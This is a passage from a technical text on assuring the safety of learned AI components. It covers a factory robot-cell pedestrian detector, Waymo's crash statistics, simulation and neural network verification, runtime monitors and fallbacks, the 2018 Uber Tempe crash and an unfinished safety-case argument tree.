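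As in the stop-sign case, successive images are too similar to count as independent trials. Even separate entries may not be independent. If a factory's 40 workers make 50,000 entries, and the detector's errors depend mainly on a person's build and clothing, the test is closer to 40 trials than to 50,000. Forty trials without a failure show only that the miss rate is likely below about 7%.

Assessors can include such dependence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of failure can change after a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets assessors include their doubts about independence in a conservative analysis. These methods prevent false confidence, but they can't make a test with 40 workers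 as informative as one with 50,000.

A detector with frozen weights satisfies the assumption of unchanged software until its developers retrain it. A component that keeps learning never satisfies it.

Finally, somebody has to judge correctly whether each trial succeeded. When the detector misses a worker, its own log records "empty", so the developers need another source, such as people who watch the recordings. They may overlook the same half-hidden worker. If they notice only half of the detector's misses, 3,000 entries with no recorded miss support a limit of two misses per 1,000 entries instead of one.

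The judgement is even harder when the system has intervened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can overrule an automated car's planned movement. Analysts can usually see afterwards whether a movement the monitor allowed was safe. But if the monitor brakes, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened from the recorded data, perhaps including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model.

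The records must also distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers. If they list only "failures", the assessor has to guess how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad find that even guesses meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest operating record for driving without a person at the wheel. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, this is about 14 million hours, less than half of what the robot cell would need for SIL 3.

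| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

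The comparison also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, police records show one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company normally has only one of its cars in a collision. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the company look about 1.7 times worse than it should.

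Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for airbags and serious injuries have no such adjustment.

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. For crashes causing serious injury or death, they imply 3, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals based on standard methods for rare events. A similar calculation from these counts, treating the human rate as exact, gives a reduction of 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The second range is wider because it is based on only three crashes. That count may rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" for this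 category if it can't get the police report in time. With five crashes instead of three, the reduction would still be 91%.

The improvement varies a lot between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human crash rate. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which another driver hit its car from behind.

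Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers, including comparisons after 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The reviewers did not examine the figures for 271.3 million miles, but others can download Waymo's crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study covering 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it was not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators that report to the federal road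 safety agency. It finds the same pattern as in Waymo's results, but its method does not use mileage and so cannot measure how often the cars crash.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than average human driving on the same city streets. They do not compare the cars with a competent and attentive driver, the standard China plans to require. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover. The human rates are also not adjusted for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only streets Waymo has already mapped.

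The record is much weaker on deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if no deaths occur, and it uses a national rate that includes country roads and motorways. If one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national figure of 1.09. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

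An engineer also can't derive the failure rate of a learned detector from this record, because a car has several sensors and other safeguards and may avoid a crash even when one network misses a pedestrian. The figures combine many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the figures by release would leave too few miles for each one, so the record is weaker evidence about the newest software than a reader might assume from the total.

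### Simulated trials

Simulation can supply far more trials than road testing. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 10 billion in simulation.

The biggest advantage of simulation is that engineers can start each trial in a rare situation. In the earlier example based on Werling and colleagues' formula, a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, and the car is allowed to fail to brake for at most one in about 67,000 of these pedestrians. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 200,000 encounters without a failure. The car would need 200 million hours on the road to meet that many pedestrians, but a simulator can generate the encounters one after another.

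The result is valid for real pedestrians only if the detector behaves the same way in the simulator as on the road, which is especially doubtful for a learned component. A simulator can supply the exact distance and speed that a conventional braking program receives, but a network receives pixels and may react to details of real clothing or rain that the simulator leaves out.

Many simulations avoid the problem by leaving the network out. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and uses it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 simulated episodes produced 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the test could reveal faults in the planner but not whether the car's cameras would have detected those objects.

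Developers who do include the network can record real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and compare the detector's answers on both versions. If the answers agree for all of 3,000 entries to the robot cell, the 3/n rule puts the rate of disagreement below one entry in 1,000. But the SIL 3 limit allows the detector to miss only one person in 20 million entries, so the comparison is too coarse by a factor of 20,000. Developers can run enough simulated trials for such a strict limit, but they can't show by comparison alone that the simulation is accurate enough. They also need reasons to believe that the remaining differences between real and simulated scenes don't matter to the detector.

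ISO has published PAS 34506, the first agreed international method for judging whether a driving simulator is trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026). The document sets out how to qualify a simulator at three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. New UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. Manufacturers can use the ISO document to support that evidence, but it does not replace the rules.

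Qualifying a simulator for a particular use is valuable because it can be adequate for one purpose and misleading for another. The same simulator might predict braking distances to within a few centimetres but render fog so badly that camera tests in the simulated fog are worthless.

### Proving a property for every input

A test covers the inputs that somebody has tried, whereas a formal proof can cover infinitely many. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

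y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the switch described earlier. It passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The inputs might be readings from two distance sensors, with y measuring how far apart the readings are. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The quickest method is to follow the range of possible values through the network. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for the fact that a − b and b − a can't both be positive.

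Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If a is at least as large as b, the second ReLU is zero and y = a − b. If b is larger, the first ReLU is zero and y = b − a. These cases cover all inputs, and y is between 0 and 1 in both.

Each further unit can double the number of cases, so modern tools try to get better bounds before they split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the ends of its graph. Using this line for both units gives

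y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the proof needs no cases. In larger networks such lines usually leave a gap, so the tool splits the problem where the bounds are too loose and tries again, a method called branch and bound. A tool can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or no answer if it runs out of time.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

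The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its experimental version used 45 small networks, each with 300 units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs for the possible advisories. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*, which introduced a tool of the same name. One property required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever an intruder is far away and much slower.

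The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The problems are now a routine test in an annual competition for verification tools. Each of the 186 combinations of network and property has a time limit of 116 seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The largest network had only 18 tasks, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Many of the other image networks use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary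 test images correctly.

Developers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove, but this reduces its accuracy. In one set of tasks, a tool had to prove that image classifiers trained in this way would still give the correct answer when the brightness of every pixel changed by up to a set number of steps out of 255. For changes of up to two steps, one network classified 83.5% of the original images correctly, and the tool could prove the correct answer for 66%. For up to eight steps, the figures for a comparable network were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 attempts had no result after 1,000 seconds.

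The verification tools are also software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and another leading tool did so 94 times. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. They hope to require proofs that a separate program can check, but don't yet. Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It had no recorded errors, but a safety assessor would still need evidence that it is correct.

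A proof may also fail to hold on the computer that runs the network, because many proofs assume exact real numbers and the computer rounds them. If an output is extremely close to the limit, whether it meets the limit can depend on the processor or the order of the additions. Engineers can reduce this problem by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

### Why a robust detector can still miss a pedestrian

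For image networks, most of these proofs concern robustness. The tool takes one image and proves that the answer doesn't change as long as every pixel stays within a small range. This rules out errors from certain attacks and some camera noise, but it doesn't prove that the detector will recognise a person.

The ranges are very small compared with ordinary changes in a scene. Suppose a worker's light overalls have a brightness of 200 and the floor behind him has a brightness of 60. If he moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels at his outline change by 140 steps. A proof for changes of up to two steps no longer covers the new image, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Another set of tasks in the competition uses camera movements instead of changes to single pixels. This is closer to what happens in a factory, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of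 a millimetre.

Robustness also means only that the output stays the same. If the detector misses a man kneeling at dusk, a tool may be able to prove that it also misses him in every slightly brighter or darker version of the image. A detector that outputs "empty" for every image is robust. The proof is useful only around images that the detector gets right, and it doesn't cover people who look different from those shown. One traffic-sign network in the competition classifies 96% of German signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese signs of the same types. Proofs around the German images would not reveal this difference.

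To prove that the detector finds a person in every image that contains one, a tool needs a mathematical definition of that set of images, and no one knows how to write such a definition in terms of pixels. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. An engineer can specify "far away and much slower" with a few inequalities, and the proof then covers every encounter that satisfies them.

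Engineers can make an image problem more like ACAS Xu by adding a second network that draws the images. In one set of competition tasks, the drawing network receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verification tool checks whether the estimate is close enough for all inputs within a small range. This lets the engineers state the property in metres. But the proof covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce, so they still have to show that these pictures include what a real camera would see.

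## Architectures that keep a wrong AI decision from causing harm

Neither tests nor proofs can show that the detector in the robot cell misses people rarely enough for SIL 3. Engineers may still be able to use it if other parts of the machine catch its errors. They would argue that an unproven AI can work safely inside a shell of conventional, proven parts. This argument has four premises:

- The shell can recognise an unsafe output without relying on the AI.
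- It does so early enough to prevent harm.
- The machine has a safe state that the shell can bring it to.
- The shell doesn't fail together with the AI.

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes three patterns for the shell: a switch to a conventional fallback, a supervisor that limits the AI's outputs, and several models that vote. According to a note, engineers can combine them, but one is enough. Rueß and Burton agree that a conventional monitor and switch can take the AI off the safety-critical path, but they expect this to work only for a rather small class of systems.

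### How much a monitor helps

Suppose an AI makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and a monitor misses 1% of these errors. One error in 100,000 hours then gets through. But the monitor may also have weaknesses in common with the AI, such as a camera that fog blinds for both. If a share c of the AI's errors has such a common cause and the monitor misses all of these, plus a share m of the rest, the rate of uncaught errors is

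λ · (c + (1 − c) · m)

where λ is the AI's own error rate. With c = 10% and m = 1%, the monitor misses 10.9% of the errors, or one in about 9,200 hours.

| Monitor's misses among the other errors | Hours per uncaught error, no common causes | Hours per uncaught error, 10% common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 9,900 |
| None | No uncaught errors | 10,000 |

If 10% of the AI's wrong decisions have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, even a monitor that catches all the others reduces the rate of undetected wrong decisions only tenfold. Engineers would do better to look for these common causes than to refine the monitor.

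It is hard to measure how many of the AI's errors the monitor misses. By the 3/n rule, engineers can show that it misses less than 1% of them if it catches 300 without missing any. If the AI makes one error per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, as long as it would take to show that the whole system meets the upper limit of SIL 1. Engineers can save time by deliberately feeding the monitor wrong outputs. But if they inject a wrong output on a clear day, the test doesn't show whether the fog that would normally cause it would also keep the monitor from catching it.

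In cars, ISO 26262 lets engineers use ASIL decomposition to split a safety requirement between two redundant elements. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D for one element and ordinary quality management for the other. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. A developer could assign D to a conventional monitor and ordinary quality management to the neural network, but nearly all the safety evidence would then have to come from the monitor. For a pedestrian detector, the monitor would have to prevent the collision without the network's help. If the developer instead used two networks at level B, they would have to show that a network can meet that level, and two networks trained on the same images are hardly independent.

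### Switching to a conventional fallback

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proven safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, rather than do the AI's job, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). For many robots, applying the brakes is enough.

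The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. A warehouse platform that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the platform covers another 0.15 metres before the next check. The monitor must brake when a stationary obstacle is 1.275 metres away, even if the AI's plan looks good. At 0.3 metres per second, 7.5 centimetres would be enough. A fixed limit of half a metre would trigger braking too late at full speed and needlessly early at low speed.

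For machines with more complicated movements, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover. If they estimate this region as too small, the monitor will often take control from an AI that was doing nothing dangerous. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for mobile robots by preparing several safe controllers and calculating the region for the current context while the robot is running. In their experiments, the design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

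### Limiting outputs to a safe range

A supervisor lets the AI make decisions, but only within limits. The AI proposes an output, a conventional function calculates the permitted range, and the supervisor cuts off anything outside it. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a friction clutch. Conventional algorithms determine whether the clutch may close and how much pressure is allowed. Within these limits, an AI looks for the way to fill the clutch with the most comfort and the least wear. If the limits are right, a bad choice by the AI makes the gear change rough but not dangerous.

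TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI's behaviour mimics the limiter, which makes the AI pointless. A fixed range is also unsuitable for a machine with inertia. For example, the command "keep going at 1.5 metres per second" is safe when the warehouse platform is three metres from a wall but dangerous when it is 1.2 metres away.

Engineers can solve this with a barrier function, a number calculated from the machine's state that is zero or higher as long as the machine can stay safe. For the platform, it could be h = d − v²/2, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The supervisor blocks any command that would make h negative. At 1.5 m/s and three metres from the wall, h is 1.875 and the supervisor allows almost any command. When h reaches zero, it allows only full braking.

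TR 5469 notes that such limits are typically conservative and don't actively bring the machine back towards safer states, so it suggests also using the barrier to trigger a conventional fallback. According to Jäger and colleagues, supervisors that constantly correct the AI can also cause chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth.

### Several models and a vote

If three detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them will miss about three people in a million. N-version programming applies this idea to software: separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the majority output is used. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that failures of separately written versions turned out to be strongly correlated.

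Knight and Leveson showed this experimentally in 1986. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the theory that it happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one scene in 100 is hard, such as a worker kneeling at dusk. Each of the three detectors misses the person in 10% of hard scenes and never in an easy one, so each still misses one person in 1,000 overall. The probability that at least two of the three miss the person in a hard scene is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Over all scenes, the majority therefore misses one person in about 3,600. The vote helps, but the miss rate is 93 times the rate calculated with independent errors.

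A summary figure can hide how much shared failures weaken a majority vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the reliability gain expected from independent failures that a majority vote delivers. The three detectors would score 72%, even though their vote misses 93 times as many people as it would if they failed independently.

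TR 5469 applies the idea to AI by having developers train several models separately, expecting that they will seldom fail on the same inputs. Separate training alone doesn't guarantee that. More usefully, the report lists ways to make the models more diverse, including different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. For the worker at dusk, a thermal camera would probably help more than a third network on the same camera, because a warm body stands out from a cold floor in any light.

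*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes an extreme case of a common cause. Two supposedly independent checks of a satellite catalogue used the same set of constants, so they always interpreted status codes the same way. Someone found the errors only by checking the catalogue's own definitions. Training labels could have the same effect in the robot cell. If the labellers never marked half-hidden people, three networks trained on their labels may all miss a half-hidden worker.

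The voting rule matters too. If the robot stops as soon as any one of the three detectors reports a person, it fails only when all three miss the person, which in the example happens once in 100,000 entries. But it stops for any detector's false alarm, so it may stop needlessly up to three times as often as with one detector.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

In all these examples, the shell had a measurement of the distance to a wall or the pressure in a clutch. If no such measurement can reveal an error, engineers can look for signs that the AI is likely to be wrong.

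One sign that an AI component's decision may be wrong is an input unlike the training data. Checking each feature of the input separately is a weak test for this. For example, a program could check that an image is no darker than the darkest training image and that the person's head is no lower than the lowest one. If the training images showed workers standing at dusk and kneeling at noon, the program would accept a worker kneeling at dusk, even though no training image showed that combination. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs therefore check combinations of features, for example by comparing the network's internal values with those that the training images produced.

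Another sign is uncertainty in the answer. Developers can train five versions of the network and compare their scores. If the scores for an image are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, which means "empty" at a threshold of 0.5, but the scores disagree so much that a monitor should stop the robot anyway. Dropout, a method that takes less computing, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random. But TR 5469 warns that networks often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. If all five versions give the kneeling worker a score of 0.02, a monitor that checks for disagreement will miss the error.

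*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds information from outside the network. For a car that parks itself, it combines the pedestrian detector's uncertainty with measurements of weather, light and speed to calculate how far the detector can be trusted at that moment. A fog measurement can reduce this trust even when the detector's confidence scores are high. The limits on these conditions come partly from simulations and need careful review. Under otherwise equal conditions, one published rule excludes speeds above 43.79 kilometres per hour, while another allows speeds above 56.64 if the rain isn't too heavy, so the two rules conflict for a car driving at 60 in light rain.

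*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares monitors for a camera system that helps aircraft land. On ordinary images, a check of the operating conditions and a detector for unfamiliar inputs together reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 on the paper's scale, but the loss of availability was 0.275. A monitor that watched for errors by the model achieved similar safety gains with a much smaller loss of availability. On artificially corrupted images, however, the detector for unfamiliar inputs provided most of the safety gain, and the model monitor added almost nothing. Developers who test monitors on only one of these sets of images could therefore choose the wrong one.

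### False alarms and late alarms

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's main rule was that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector's confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or obstructed views, the detector violated its requirement 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

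The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but the samples are small. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, and by the same method the monitor could be missing up to 21% of failures.

Results have been less encouraging for robots that use learned control policies to follow spoken or written instructions. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor flagged 94.1% of failing runs in one set of simulated tasks, but also raised false alarms in 8.2% of successful runs. A different rule for updating the alarm threshold cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor then caught only 29.4% of failures. If a robot fails in ten of 1,000 runs, the first rule would catch about nine failures and raise about 81 false alarms, while the second would catch about three and raise about five. When several conditions changed at once, 19% to 37%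 of successful runs set off an alarm.

Thresholds also don't transfer well to new conditions. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor with a better guarantee, for barrier functions that are themselves learned. If the barrier is valid, the chance of any alarm during a run provably stays below a limit the engineers choose. The guarantee doesn't cover how many real dangers the monitor misses.

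*RESCUE* also tested whether the alarms came in time to help. Under its main test condition, every monitor raised more than half of its measurable alarms after the last moment when intervention could have saved the run. With one robot policy, an alarm at a random time would have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, and the timing of one learned monitor was no better than random. A high detection rate does little for safety if most detections come too late, so developers should report how many failures the monitor catches while there is still time to act.

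### Robots, cars and aircraft

The premises hold well for **a robot arm's speed near people**. Suppose a learned planner chooses the speed, and a conventional laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object. The arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.6 seconds to stop, during which it moves 0.35 metres and a worker walks 0.96 metres towards it. The limiter therefore allows this speed only if the nearest object is at least 1.31 metres away. At 2 metres per second, the minimum distance is 2.96 metres. If the planner chooses 2 metres per second when someone is 2 metres away, the limiter reduces the speed to about 1.45 metres per second.

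The limiter doesn't have to detect whether the object is a person, and it has its own sensor. The arm can stop in a fraction of a second, and standing still is usually safe. The engineers still have to justify the assumed walking speed, but they can do so without any knowledge of the planner.

**Trajectory planning** is harder to monitor. Wäschle and colleagues doubt that a conventional program can monitor an AI that plans a car's path, because the problem is too general and has too many possible solutions. This objection is only partly right, because the monitor just has to reject paths that lead to a collision, which is much easier than finding the best path or comparing all the good ones.

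However, whether a path leads to a collision depends on what other people do. A cautious monitor could assume that anyone on the pavement may step into the road at any moment. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop before reaching a pedestrian 5 metres ahead only if it is travelling at about 20 kilometres per hour or less, so on a busy street the monitor would constantly hold the car to about that speed. A less cautious monitor has to predict which pedestrians will stay where they are, and its predictions can be wrong for the same reasons as the planner's.

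For **perception**, the shell often has no independent way to check the AI's output. In the two failures that Yang and Wang's monitor missed, the detector registered the pedestrian but confidently classified him as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that the AI must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. Testers can apply this rule in a simulation, where they know what every object is. A monitor in a real car can't apply it without a reliable way to identify pedestrians, which would make the detector unnecessary.

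*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tries to work around this. The method uses data to estimate which real situations could lie behind a given output of the perception system, so that the car can allow for errors. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, the car was always safe with perfect perception, but with the learned system it collided or left its lane in 45. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45. In the other 12, the real situation was outside the estimated set, so the safety guarantee didn't apply. The method helps, but its guarantee depends on the quality of the data behind the estimate. Where possible, it is better to add a sensor that works on a different physical principle, or to base the safety function on something simpler, such as distance.

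**Emergency braking** has no output that is safe by default. Rueß and Burton note that wrongful braking can itself cause severe harm, and that the system has to react too quickly for a human to intervene. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but that can't rule out a false alarm rate of 3.6% per run. If each run represents a minute of driving, this rate could mean about two needless emergency stops an hour, or roughly 2,000 in 1,000 hours. Suppose one needless stop in 1,000 injures somebody in a rear-end collision, and a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours. The monitor would then cause about two injuries for every one it could prevent. At one needless stop in ten hours, it would cause only 0.1 injuries for every one it could prevent, and would be well worth having.

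**An aircraft** can't stop in the air, so its fallback must keep working for much longer than a robot's brakes. If a monitor rejects the camera system's output during landing, the pilots can climb away and try again, but they still have to land. Suppose an aircraft switches to its fallback once in 1,000 hours and then needs another hour to reach an airport. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 hours, the aircraft loses both systems once in ten million hours of flight. The risk is 4,000 times smaller for a robot that uses its brakes as often, if they are equally dependable and each stop takes 0.9 seconds.

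Sometimes there may be no conventional fallback, for example if a damaged aircraft can fly only with the help of an adaptive network. Ladkin reports that if an aircraft had gone out of control during NASA's test flights with such networks, it could have come down tens of kilometres away. NASA flew over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert, which protected people on the ground but not the pilots.

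### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with one operator at the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
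|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "other" and vehicle |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but holds back braking |
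| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had seen people do this.

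Uber designed the system to delay braking because it was worried about false alarms. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It didn't warn the operator during that second. After that, it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision completely. Braking at the maximum permitted 7 metres per second squared, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to under 20 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 miles per hour.

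The NTSB accepts that holding back an action for a moment may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But Uber had removed other protection that could have made up for the delay. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake unit had no rule for conflicting commands.

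Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because the manufacturer ran the simulation and assumed ideal sensors. But a British research centre recreated the situation on a test track with the same model of car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

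That left the operator as the main fallback. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, the last time from six seconds to one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

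Even if the operator had caught every error that occurred while she was looking up, she would have missed about a third of all errors. An AI that made one dangerous error every 1,000 hours would still have made an uncaught one about every 2,900 hours. The NTSB also cites research that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. An engineer therefore can't assume that an operator's miss rate in tests of an early version will stay the same as the AI improves.

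About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable.

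## The safety case: joining requirements to evidence

By now the engineers of the robot cell might have a requirement for the detector, test results, a proof about small changes in brightness, and a monitor. They still have to use these to show that the cell is safe. A test result helps show this only if the test matches the requirement and the requirement follows from the hazard. A safety case sets out these links so that somebody else can check them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require a safety case.

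### A small argument tree

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 entries". Evidence is a result or document that supports a claim, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and an assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use an ISO definition under which a claim also states a limit on its own uncertainty, so the engineers have to state how sure they are as well as how often the detector may fail.

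Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to draw such an argument. Claims appear as goals. Strategies break them down into smaller goals until each has a "solution", which is GSN's word for a piece of evidence. For the detector, a small tree could look like this:

- Goal G1: In this cell, the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 entries.
  - Context C1: People enter on foot through the gate, in normal factory lighting.
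  - Assumption A1: Future entrants will resemble those in the test in build, clothing and posture.
  - Strategy S1: Argue separately about the requirement, the model and the installation.
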